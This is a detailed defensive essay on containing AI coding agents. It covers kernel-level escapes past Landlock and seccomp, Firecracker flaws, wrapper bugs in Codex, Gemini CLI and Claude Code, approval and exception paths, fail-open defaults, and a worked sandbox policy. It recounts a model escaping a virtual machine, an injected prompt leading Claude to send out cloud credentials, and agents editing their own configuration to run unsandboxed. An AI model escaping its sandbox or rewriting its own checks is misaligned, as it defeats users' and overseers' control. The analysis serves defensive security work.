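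The claim that no container escape technique can bypass Landlock and seccomp is too broad, because an escape through a kernel flaw can bypass both. NVIDIA itself says that the host kernel enforces these two features, and the same kernel provides the container's namespaces. Red Hat pointed out in July 2026 that Landlock, seccomp and OpenShell's network proxy all rely on that kernel being intact. Code that takes control of the kernel can ignore all three at once, and may also be able to alter the proxy and the supervisor, which run on the same kernel.

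Red Hat also tested this by running the same coding agent in three set-ups: OpenShell alone, a virtual machine from the Kata Containers project alone, and OpenShell inside such a virtual machine. In each, the testers tried to send secrets to an outside server and then to affect the host through a known kernel flaw. OpenShell alone stopped the leak but not the kernel attack. The virtual machine alone stopped the kernel attack but not the leak, and the combination stopped both. Red Hat sells a product built on Kata Containers, and two attacks cannot show how often either gap matters. But the result is as expected from the designs, since the virtual machine had a separate kernel but no network policy.

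On a Mac, OpenShell runs inside Docker Desktop's Linux virtual machine, so a guest kernel enforces Landlock. NVIDIA says the guarantees are the same within that virtual machine. The trusted components differ, though, because code that takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the Mac.

### Which restrictions survive in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces four of them, and software outside the virtual machine enforces the other two, so only those two still work if the agent gains full control inside the guest.

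Cowork's agent, for example, originally ran as an ordinary Linux user. As with Landlock, the guest kernel enforces that user's limits, so whoever controls the kernel can ignore them. The guest still cannot give itself access to more of the host's folders. Cowork mounts the workspace folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, and keeps credentials in the host's keychain. An agent with full control of the guest could still damage everything in the workspace.

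Anthropic says it deliberately keeps the four inner mechanisms minimal because it relies mainly on the outer ones. The inner mechanisms can still stop mistakes and weaker attacks, but for a user who assumes, as Prasakis does, that the agent is hostile, only the two outer ones count. Anthropic later added a proxy inside the guest to check requests to Anthropic's own service, but an agent that controls the guest kernel could presumably get around that too.

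Anthropic has since moved the agent program out of the virtual machine, because the agent couldn't respond when the machine failed to start. Anthropic calls the effect on security minimal, since commands still run inside the virtual machine, which limits what they can do. That seems fair for the commands, but the agent program now runs on the host, so users must trust it too. In the first version, no process outside the virtual machine was authorized to make exceptions to the limits.

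Strong isolation also hides the agent from the people who monitor the computer. Companies found that Cowork appeared in their security software only as an opaque virtual machine process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Firecracker's design and what has changed

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' programs on shared machines. Lambda had previously put each program in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine. Blocking more system calls strengthens a container's isolation but breaks some customers' programs. Agache and colleagues wanted to avoid that tradeoff, and also to run thousands of unmodified Linux programs on one machine, start them quickly, run them at near-native speed, and promise them more memory and processor time in total than the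 machine had. Supporting unmodified Linux programs ruled out relying on a language runtime for isolation.

Firecracker kept KVM but replaced QEMU, a general-purpose monitor that simulates more than 40 devices. In 2020, Firecracker simulated a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. It had no BIOS, USB, graphics or PCI (the standard way for a computer to connect devices), and could not start Windows. These omissions let a microVM reach the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and use less than 5 MB of extra memory.

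Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which a companion program called the jailer can put in a shared-kernel sandbox. In the 2020 design, the jailer's seccomp filter permitted 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. A guest that takes over the Firecracker process still has to get past this filter. Firecracker relies on Linux for scheduling, memory management and much of the disk and network work, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its trusted computing base larger.

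The device list has grown since then. According to Firecracker's release notes, version 1.13 (2025) added optional PCI support, version 1.14 added a persistent-memory device and a way to add memory to a running guest, and version 1.16 (2026) included a developer preview of attaching and removing devices while a microVM runs. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (April 2026) describes a flaw in the PCI code that could let a guest crash the monitor or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Users can leave PCI off, and machines with the default settings were not affected.

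Extra barriers are also code that can fail. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, the "second line of defense", that could have let someone overwrite files on the host.

### Device count and patching

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 a cyber-capable model repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine but did not escape Firecracker in the time it was given.

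This supports Amazon's decision to leave devices out. A hostile guest can send input to the code that simulates each device, so the developer should turn off displays, USB and anything else her tests don't use. The same evidence does not show that Firecracker is safe. Anderson's warning about hired attackers who find no flaw also applies to models.

Two months later, a researcher did escape from a Firecracker microVM. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code, which handles packets from guests. An early report, Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, had attributed it to KVM. The researcher ran Firecracker with administrator rights and without the jailer, which is not how Amazon intends people to use it, and AWS said its own services were not affected. The jailer might have limited the damage, but the flaw was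 in the host kernel, which enforces the jailer's restrictions.

Firecracker's short device list did not help here, because a network card is one of the few devices it keeps, and the faulty Linux code handled that card's traffic. IPv4 networking is among the most heavily used code in the kernel, which weakens the argument that frequently used code is safe to rely on. A guest without a network card would not have reached this code, but a coding agent usually needs some way to download packages.

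Patching therefore has to cover the host kernel, the monitor and the monitor's libraries. Only the host's operator could fix the October flaw, by installing a new kernel and restarting the machine. Trail of Bits recommends a Linux distribution that ships updates quickly, because some distributions can take a long time to deliver fixes. It also suggests limiting how long an agent can work and giving each run a fresh environment, so that an attacker has less time and cannot build on earlier progress.

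### Why Seatbelt and microVMs are hard to rank

Prasakis was right not to rank Seatbelt and microVMs without specifying a threat. If the developer fears that an agent will exploit a flaw in the macOS kernel, a microVM looks better, because the agent's commands cannot call that kernel directly.

Suppose instead that she fears a planted instruction will make the agent send her SSH key to a stranger. The kernel boundary hardly matters then, because the attack needs no flaw in it. A Seatbelt sandbox that denies access to the key and sends all traffic through a strict proxy will protect her, but a microVM with her home directory mounted and an open network will not. In a similar case in Red Hat's test on Linux, the set-up with its own kernel leaked secrets that the shared-kernel set-up did not leak.

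Anthropic's experience suggests that this second kind of failure deserves at least as much attention as the first. The company reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. This is only one company's record, and it provides little evidence about attackers who look for kernel flaws.

Published scales do not settle the ranking either. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that scores seven layers separately, including compute isolation, files, network and credentials. For strength, it gives 3 points to limits that the kernel enforces irreversibly and 4 to "structural" ones. A microVM could therefore score higher than Seatbelt on compute isolation and lower on network, and the developer would still have to decide which layer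 matters more to her.

Her choice also affects whom she has to trust. Seatbelt comes from Apple, which already supplies her Mac's kernel. A third-party microVM product still depends on that kernel and adds a monitor, its libraries and file-sharing code from other suppliers. If her main worry is a malicious update from one of those suppliers, Seatbelt may be safer, even though it exposes more of the kernel to the agent.

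## The wrapper code and the agent program around it

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and a hypervisor enforce whatever rules they receive, even wrong ones. For the developer's test run, the wrapper translates her policy into those rules. The agent program controls when to call the wrapper and, in some products, whether to call it. The wrapper and the agent program are both much newer than the kernel features they rely on, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all fixed flaws in theirs.

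### From a policy to a running command

Suppose the developer's policy lets commands write only in the project and gives them no network access. Wrappers differ in detail, but a typical one does five things:

1. *Read the policy.* The wrapper collects rules from one or more settings files and merges them. It has to decide what an empty or missing entry means.
2. *Resolve paths.* It replaces shorthand such as `.` (the current directory) and `~` (the home directory) with full paths, and follows symbolic links to the real files.
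3. *Build the restriction.* It translates the rules into the kernel's terms, such as a list of mounts for bubblewrap or a profile for Seatbelt.
4. *Drop privileges.* It gives up any rights that the set-up needed but the command should not have.
5. *Start the command* with the restriction already in place.

If the wrapper makes a mistake, the kernel feature still works but enforces a different rule from the one the developer wrote. She may get no error message, and her tests may well pass.

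Paths in Claude Code's settings are easy to get wrong. In the sandbox settings, `.` means the project if the rule is in the project's settings file, but `~/.claude` if the rule is in the user's own settings. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who blocks reading from her home directory and then allows `.` again. If she saves this in her user settings, commands can't read the project, and she will notice quickly. But if she saves a rule there that denies access to `./secrets`, it protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, the project's secrets stay readable, and nothing fails. A leading slash also has two meanings, because `/build` is a full path in the sandbox settings but a path inside the project in Claude Code's permission rules for reading and editing.

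The third step can also go wrong if the wrapper gives its instructions in the wrong order. On Linux, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses bubblewrap to make the whole file tree read-only, puts a writable project folder on top, and then makes the project's `.git` folder read-only again. If the wrapper did the last two in the opposite order, the writable folder would cover the protected one, and the agent could change `.git` even though the kernel had carried out both instructions correctly.

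An earlier Codex wrapper used Landlock, whose rules can only grant access. Once the wrapper allowed writes to the project, Landlock alone could not block writes to `.git`. According to the change notes for *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI's developers added read-only mounts to address this in January 2026 but removed them a day later. Wrapper code can change this quickly, so a review applies only to the version the reviewer read.

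### Three published flaws

In the sandbox-runtime flaw mentioned above, an empty list of allowed domains kept the network limit from working properly. A developer who allowed no domains could therefore have had less protection than one who allowed a single domain. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists version 0.0.16 as the fix.

Versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex's command-line program could let the model's output set the folder in which commands could write, even if it was outside the one where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this allowed writes and commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The block on network access still worked. Version 0.39.0 fixed the flaw by basing the boundary on where the user started the session, and version 0.4.12 fixed it in the extension for code editors.

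The Codex flaw violates Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, because the agent could supply one of the values the check used without altering any code. When reviewing a wrapper, it is therefore worth checking whether any value in the restriction could have come from the model or from a file the model can edit.

Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, ignored its operator's detailed list of permitted tools when it ran in a mode that executes commands without asking for approval. An operator who permitted only the harmless command `echo` had in effect permitted every command. When the program ran without a person present, it also automatically trusted project folders and loaded settings from them. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists version 0.39.1 as the fix for both problems, and version 0.1.22 for the related GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically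 on code repositories.

The problem with trusted folders could let code run on the host before the sandbox started, according to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Even a flawless container can't protect the host from code that runs before the container starts. Anthropic fixed three similar problems in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder.

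Severity ratings are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters to a particular user. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the sandbox-runtime flaw as low, at 1.8 out of 10, but the flaw broke the promises about project data and outsiders for the developer whose policy was "no network". The Gemini flaw scores 10.0 in OSV but 7.8 in INCIBE on version 3 of the same scale. The developer would do better to compare each flaw's described effect with her own promises.

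### Building a wrapper without a ready-made sandbox

The wrappers for macOS and Linux can use kernel features that suit a coding agent fairly well. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI could not do the same on Windows. He considered three existing features:

- *AppContainer* suits programs that know in advance what they need to access, but a coding agent may start almost any tool.
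- *Windows Sandbox* is a disposable virtual machine that can't work directly on the user's files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it.
- *Integrity labels* mark how far Windows trusts a file or process. To let the agent write in the project, OpenAI would have had to open the folder to every low-trust process on the computer.

OpenAI therefore combined smaller Windows features. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers, and a program can create extra ones that belong to no real user. The first prototype created an identifier called `sandbox-write`, gave it permission to write in the project, and denied it that permission in `.git` and two settings folders. Commands ran under a token that made Windows allow a write only if both the user and at least one identifier on a short list, which included `sandbox-write`, had permission.

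The prototype's network limit was much weaker. OpenAI wanted a sandbox that worked without administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall. The wrapper set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones. Ordinary developer tools mostly respected this, but any program could bypass it by opening its own connection. Wiesen calls the limit "advisory" and says OpenAI did not design it to withstand hostile code. By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, it prevented mistakes but did not provide security.

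The final design drops the rule against administrator rights. A separate set-up program uses these rights to create two Windows users, and firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one of them. To run a command, Codex starts a small program called the command runner as one of these users. The runner creates the restricted token and starts the command under it. OpenAI needed the runner because the agent program runs as the real user, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process with another user's restricted token.

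This made the network limit much stronger but added to the TCB. The limit now depends on the set-up program, the firewall rules, the command runner and the stored passwords of the two new users. Windows still enforces the limit, but OpenAI's code chooses the users, permissions and rules. A mistake in those choices could cause the same kind of failure as the empty list in Anthropic's wrapper.

### Is the home-made layer the weakest?

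Anthropic concludes from its own products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Attackers have been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before AI agents existed, so when Anthropic prepared claude.ai's code-execution feature, it focused its review on the newer parts around them. Its proxy later failed while the standard parts held. The three published flaws also fit this pattern, since none needed a fault in an operating system kernel.

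Anthropic published its account in May 2026, before the August escapes from an ordinary virtual machine and the October escape from Firecracker, both standard components. These escapes show that mature components can be unsafe, but Anthropic's claim was about which layer is weakest.

The evidence for that narrower claim is suggestive, but reporting skews it. People report flaws in Anthropic's proxy to Anthropic but usually report Linux flaws to the kernel's developers, so a company's own incident record will contain more flaws in its own code, even if attackers could have used either. Raw counts of published flaws have the opposite bias and overstate the danger from the kernel.

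Age and scrutiny probably matter more than who wrote the code. Firecracker began as a home-made component at Amazon, and years of customer use have tested it. One of its 2026 flaws was in the recently added PCI support, but another was in the jailer, which had existed for years, so newness doesn't explain every flaw. The hardest case for Anthropic's view is the October flaw, which was in some of the most heavily used code in Linux.

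A mistake in sandbox-runtime affects the products that use it, perhaps only under one setting, and a new release fixes it. A kernel flaw can affect every shared-kernel sandbox on the machine, and the fix may require a restart. Kernel flaws have usually taken more skill to exploit, but the August escapes suggest that this difficulty is becoming a less reliable protection as models become more capable.

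Anthropic's thesis is therefore most useful for deciding where to spend review time. Someone choosing a sandbox should first review the parts that only its vendor uses, because few other people have tested them. Fast updates are a better defense against kernel and hypervisor flaws, since a buyer is unlikely to find those by reading the code.

### When the agent program can grant exceptions

An agent program that runs outside the sandbox with the developer's rights is already in the trusted computing base (TCB). If it also decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, it can break the policy without malice or a coding error by accepting a bad reason for an exception.

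Claude Code works this way if the developer leaves on the setting that lets it retry failed commands outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the permission mode determines who decides on a retry:

| Permission mode | Who decides on a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept-edits | The user, who sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| Auto | A second model, which classifies the command |
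| Don't-ask | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass-permissions | Nobody, because the command runs without a prompt |

A standing rule can also approve a retry outside the sandbox. For example, a developer who only wants fewer interruptions might tell Claude Code to allow every command that begins with `curl`, a program for sending and fetching data. Claude Code could then retry those commands outside the sandbox without prompting her. To prevent this, she can add a rule that forces a prompt for every such retry, or use strict sandbox mode, in which Claude Code ignores requests to leave the sandbox.

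Strict mode doesn't by itself cancel the list of excluded commands, which always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that an excluded command may act on a file that the agent can edit. For example, if the developer excludes a trusted tool such as Docker Compose, which follows instructions in a project file, the agent could write instructions that the tool would then carry out with the developer's full access.

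Codex has similar exceptions. It can ask to go beyond its sandbox, and OpenAI lets users choose whether a person or a reviewer agent answers eligible requests. OpenAI also offers rules that allow, forbid or prompt for commands outside the sandbox, based on how the command begins. In describing its own use of Codex, OpenAI calls the sandbox the technical boundary and the approval policy the rule for when Codex must ask. A user has to judge the two together, because the approval policy can let Codex act outside the sandbox.

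Decisions that each look sensible can also combine to leak secrets. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes tests of agent programs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee. In one pattern, the program approves a command because the command only reads data, and a later stage publishes the output by default. Anthropic's automated pipeline leaked secrets in his tests even though it ran dozens of checks. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but he then found others in the same part of the design.

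Meged recommends checking trust again when a later stage uses a result. His company sells automated penetration testing, so he benefits if the problem looks large, but the advice doesn't depend on how common the problem is. For the developer, the advice means tracking where a command's output goes as well as the command itself. If she lets the agent's test log go straight to a public web page, her promise about project data depends on whatever controls the log's contents.

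### Why Cowork moved its agent program out of the virtual machine

Claude Code is for developers, who can often judge a shell command, but Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't. Anthropic therefore wanted Cowork to have a limit that was always on and did not depend on the user's answer, so its first design had no way to grant an exception.

Anthropic gave up this arrangement for reliability. It moved the agent loop, the part of the agent program that passes messages between the model and its tools, to the host. There, the agent can help the user find the fault if the virtual machine doesn't start.

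Whether this brings back Claude Code's weakness depends on what the outer program can do. If it can only send commands into the virtual machine, a misled model still can't get a command to run on the host. If it can also run commands on the host, the policy depends on how the program uses that ability.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with other programs there, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators decide which to enable.

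Even a local server from a trusted supplier needs more care than ordinary software, because it sits between the agent and the host. A server with no malicious code still carries out the requests it receives. If it offers a tool that deletes database records, a misled agent can delete records on the host without escaping the sandbox. The user therefore has to check what each local server can do, as well as who wrote it.

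### The user who approves

The developer is in the TCB, by the formal test above, if she can approve an exception that would break a promise. She is trusted to refuse every request that the policy forbids, which takes time, attention and enough knowledge to see what a command will do.

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure of carelessness would be how often users approve harmful requests.

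Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch for signs that something has gone wrong instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write longer commands and users run several agents at once.

The sandbox helps by removing most permission prompts. Anthropic reported an 84% cut, so a developer who previously answered 100 prompts would answer about 16. She may read those more carefully, and she will need to, because they are more likely to involve a new server or a command that needs to run outside the sandbox. The 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

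A model can take over the remaining approvals, but it also makes mistakes. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. If an agent attempted five such actions and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be about a 61% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) that at least one did, though real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, but when it wrongly approves a retry outside the sandbox, the command runs without the sandbox's protection.

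A user's approval offers no protection if the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like a routine task. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions seemed to the model to be what the user wanted. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped this, because they apply no matter who gives the instruction.

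The developer can make some of these decisions in advance. Strict sandbox mode stops retries outside the sandbox, and a separate strict allowlist setting makes Claude Code refuse unapproved servers without asking her. Some tools will then fail until she changes the policy, but she can do that when she isn't being prompted in the middle of a task.

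## Configuration: who writes the rules and what happens by default

The developer records such decisions in a settings file, a short text file that Claude Code reads before it restricts a command. The file has no permissions of its own, but one added line can take a command out of the sandbox or open her home directory to it. Anyone who can write the file can therefore break the policy without finding a flaw in any program, and belongs in the TCB. Several parties can write such rules:

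- *The vendor* chooses the defaults, which apply wherever nobody else has set a value. In Claude Code, the sandbox itself is off by default.
- *An administrator* can deploy settings to every computer in an organization.
- *The user* writes her own settings, sometimes without opening a file. If she answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a standing rule for her.
- *The project's repository* can include a settings file, which arrives with the code when she clones it.
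- *The agent* edits files in the project, and some of those may be settings files.

The vendor can change the defaults. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ran most sandboxed commands without prompting by default until version 2.1.324, and now prompts unless the user turns on automatic approval. That change made the default more cautious, but the next one may not. The developer should write down every setting her policy depends on, even where the default already suits her.

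### Which setting wins

When two files set the same key, the product needs an order of precedence. Anthropic publishes one for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Config basics* gives one for Codex:

| Rank | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings that the organization manages | Command-line options |
| 2 | Settings passed on the command line | Project files, nearest folder first, if the user trusts the project |
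| 3 | The user's private file for this project | A profile file that the user selects |
| 4 | The project's shared file | The user's own file |
| 5 | The user's own file | The machine-wide system file |
| 6 | Built-in defaults | Built-in defaults |

Both products give the project's shared settings file precedence over the user's own. That makes sense for a preference such as which model to use, but for a sandbox it can let a stranger's repository override the laptop owner's settings. Since version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project can no longer turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the developer has turned them off in her own file.

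Both tools also ignore some keys in project files. A repository cannot switch off Claude Code's file restrictions, for example. Codex ignores a project's choice of model provider, notification program and telemetry destination, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. The reference does not list the sandbox level among the ignored keys, so a trusted project can apparently set it.

An administrator who uses Codex could easily put a restriction in the wrong file. The user's own configuration file overrides the machine-wide one, so the machine-wide file only sets defaults. To enforce a limit, the organization needs a separate file, `requirements.toml`, which can forbid values such as full access.

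A file's rank matters less for lists, because Claude Code merges most lists from all the files it loads. Merging is safe for a list of forbidden paths, since another author can only add restrictions, but it lets anyone who writes one of the files loosen the policy by adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. An administrator can lock the lists of readable paths and network domains so that only managed entries count. Anthropic offers no such lock for the commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can always add another. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, is stricter about domains. If the administrator sets a list of permitted domains, it completely replaces the user's list.

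Claude Code has a partial remedy, which Anthropic calls an "admin-required" sandbox. In this mode, Claude Code ignores entries in a repository's files that would loosen the sandbox, including excluded commands, but still applies the repository's restrictions. An individual developer can also enable this mode by turning off unsandboxed retries in settings she passes on the command line; turning them off in her own settings file is not enough.

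### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox fails open if it lets work continue unrestricted when the component that enforces its restrictions is missing or broken. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should instead deny access by default, because people soon complain about a mechanism that wrongly refuses access and get it repaired, but they may not notice one that wrongly permits it.

Claude Code fails open by default. If bubblewrap is missing, or the sandbox doesn't support the operating system (native Windows, for example), commands run unsandboxed. The `failIfUnavailable` setting changes this, but Anthropic still lists its default as false. An older version of Anthropic's documentation mentions a warning when the sandbox is unavailable, but the current version does not, so the developer may not see one.

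With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude Code exits at startup if the sandbox can't start. If the sandbox passes the startup check and then fails to initialize, the session continues but Claude Code refuses each sandboxed command. The exception is a session on Anthropic's own servers, which can start anyway, with a warning, and does not enforce the user's file and network rules.

Failing open lets people on unsupported systems still use the product, and Claude Code's permission checks still apply. The developer would probably notice the extra prompts in manual mode, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, the commands would run with her full rights.

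Devin lets the administrator decide whether users can run its command-line program without an operating-system sandbox. Devin has no such sandbox on Windows yet, so users there can run the program if the organization sets sandbox enforcement to "Optional", but not if it is "Required". For Codex on Windows, OpenAI recommends the "elevated" sandbox and offers an "unelevated" one for users who lack administrator rights or whose set-up fails. The unelevated sandbox still keeps some restrictions in place, though the network limit in OpenAI's early prototype without administrator rights was only advisory.

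Parts of a sandbox can also be missing while the rest works. Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional, so `failIfUnavailable` presumably doesn't require it. Similarly, some rules against editing files contain wildcards that work on a Mac but have no effect on sandboxed commands on Linux, so the same settings file may enforce different rules on different team members' machines.

A typing mistake in a settings file can turn the sandbox off. Claude Code's settings files must be strictly valid JSON, so one extra comma makes a file invalid. In an interactive session, Claude Code reports the error and lets the user fix the file, exit, or continue without the broken settings. In an unattended run, according to Anthropic, it skips a broken user or project file and continues. If that file enabled the sandbox, the sandbox will be off, and a `failIfUnavailable` setting in the same file will have no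 effect.

The developer can test for all of this by asking Claude to do something the policy forbids, such as creating a file in her home directory. Anthropic warns against typing the command herself at Claude Code's shell prompt, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a user first opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether she trusts it. The question is useful only if the folder's contents have no effect until she answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let the contents take effect earlier. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read project settings during startup, before it showed the question, so the hook ran with the developer's rights regardless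 of her answer. In the other two cases, the program also processed input from the folder before the user answered.

The fault here was in the order of two steps in the agent program. No sandbox component failed, since hooks run outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it parses or executes the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections like a request from the internet.

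Under the current rules, project settings that loosen the policy by allowing commands, adding directories or setting most environment variables take effect only after the user trusts the project, while those that tighten it by forbidding an action or requiring a prompt apply immediately. This is sensible because a hostile repository gains little by restricting the agent. Codex is simpler and skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules entirely if the user marks the project as untrusted.

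Asking users to trust a project before applying its settings has limits. Anthropic notes that non-interactive runs never show the trust prompt and apply a project's environment variables at startup. Whoever sets up an automated job therefore has to decide in advance which repositories it may open. Trusting a folder also covers later changes to its settings. Claude Code reloads settings files when they change, so rules that a colleague commits next week can take effect in a folder that the developer trusted today.

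Claude Code normally applies the allow rules in a user's private project file without waiting for the trust step, because the user presumably wrote that file. If git tracks the file, someone else may have written it, so Claude Code applies its allow rules only after the trust step.

### Why the agent must not write its own configuration

The agent is the only author on the list that the policy treats as hostile. If it can edit its own settings, the sandbox fails Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof. Claude Code applies changes to its file rules to the running session, so a command that managed to add a writable path would let the next command write there without a restart.

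NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives advice from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. It lists three controls as mandatory: limiting network access to known destinations, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files "no matter where they are located".

The rule about configuration is needed in addition to the one about writes outside the project because many configuration files are inside the project, where the agent needs to write. Some of them contain the commands for hooks and for starting MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file can get a command to run with the user's full rights, even if the kernel and the wrapper work perfectly. Other configuration files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, hold standing instructions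 for the model, so an instruction planted there can affect later sessions. If the user commits the changed file, it also reaches everybody who clones the repository.

Under NVIDIA's guidance, an agent can make most writes outside the project if the user approves each one. It can't change configuration files even with approval; only the user may change them, by editing them directly. NVIDIA doesn't explain why approval isn't enough, but it warns elsewhere that people get used to approving prompts without reading them. A mistaken approval is also more harmful here than for an ordinary file, because it can change how the program handles every later request.

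The rule still matters when the whole agent program runs in a virtual machine. A changed hook would run inside the virtual machine too, but like an edited build file, it may run unsandboxed once the project returns to the host. NVIDIA also only recommends putting the whole development environment in a sandbox, so it cannot assume that hooks are confined.

Claude Code's sandbox follows most of this advice. Sandboxed commands can't write to its settings files, to the folders that hold hooks and skills, or to the project's `.mcp.json`, and no rule that allows writing can override this. If a settings file is missing on Linux, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs, so the command can't create one. But the list of protected paths doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`, and the protection applies only to sandboxed commands, not to the built-in editing tools. Codex protects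 its own `.codex` folder within the project.

The protection can interfere with ordinary work. If another branch has different skills files, switching to it fails inside the sandbox because git cannot replace them. Claude may then offer to run the command outside the sandbox. The developer would do better to switch branches herself, after checking what the new files contain.

### A policy, line by line

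Suppose the developer uses a Mac and has saved this policy in her own settings file. She works on a project in `~/work/shop`, whose tests need a database that runs in Docker.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/work", "~/.config"]
    },
    "excludedCommands": ["docker *"],
    "network": {
      "allowUnixSockets": ["/var/run/docker.sock"]
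    }
  }
}
```

*The read rule* rightly closes her home directory but then reopens too much of it. She needed one build tool's settings from `~/.config`, but GitHub's command-line program can keep its access token in the same folder. Her promise that commands cannot read her tokens is now false even if every component works. If her goal is only to keep the token on the laptop, the read rule no longer helps, and the proxy alone has to prevent the leak. Opening `~/work` also exposes her other projects and any passwords in them.

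*The excluded command* adds the Docker program, its background service, and whoever or whatever approves the command to the TCB for all four promises. It also adds the project file that specifies what Docker Compose starts, and the agent can edit that file.

*The socket* lets any sandboxed program send requests to Docker's background service without a prompt. This is more dangerous than the excluded command, which still goes through Claude Code's permission checks. `docker` commands that already run outside the sandbox don't need the socket. On Linux, Claude Code ignores the list of allowed sockets because its seccomp filter can't inspect socket paths, so the only way to permit one socket is to permit them all.

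She also left two risky defaults in place, failing open and retries outside the sandbox. A tighter version changes both:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/work/shop", "~/.config/shop-build"]
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [{ "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }]
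    },
    "excludedCommands": ["docker compose -f compose.yaml up -d"]
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.config/gh/**)",
      "Edit(~/work/shop/compose.yaml)"
    ],
    "ask": ["Bash(docker compose -f compose.yaml up -d)"]
  }
}
```

Commands can now read one project and one tool's settings, and they no longer receive the GitHub token through an environment variable. The rules under `deny` also apply to Claude's built-in file tools. The exclusion has no wildcard, so it matches only that exact command. The rule under `ask` forces a prompt each time. The agent can't edit `compose.yaml`, and naming the file with `-f` stops Docker Compose from automatically loading a second file that the agent could create. If `compose.yaml` refers to other files in the project, the developer has to protect or read those too.

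The TCB still includes Docker, and it includes the developer when she answers the prompt. Some tools will fail at first because they keep caches in her home directory, and she will have to allow access to those folders one by one.

She should save this policy outside the project and pass it to Claude Code with the `--settings` option. The policy turns off unsandboxed retries, so passing it this way makes the sandbox admin-required, and a repository cannot add its own excluded commands to hers. If she kept the policy in her ordinary settings file, the two lists of excluded commands would merge.

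Excluding a command from the sandbox can sometimes be worth the risk. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a configuration for agents that handle security reports before publication. It denies sandboxed commands access to the home directory but runs GitHub's program, `gh`, outside the sandbox, so that `gh` can use its token while other commands and Claude's file tools cannot read it. In exchange, the user has to trust `gh` with full access and an unfiltered network connection. Apache Magpie's developers admit that rules based on a command's text don't stop a determined attacker, and that for `gh` they depend on a person confirming each action that changes anything.

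## Filtering proxies and credential handling

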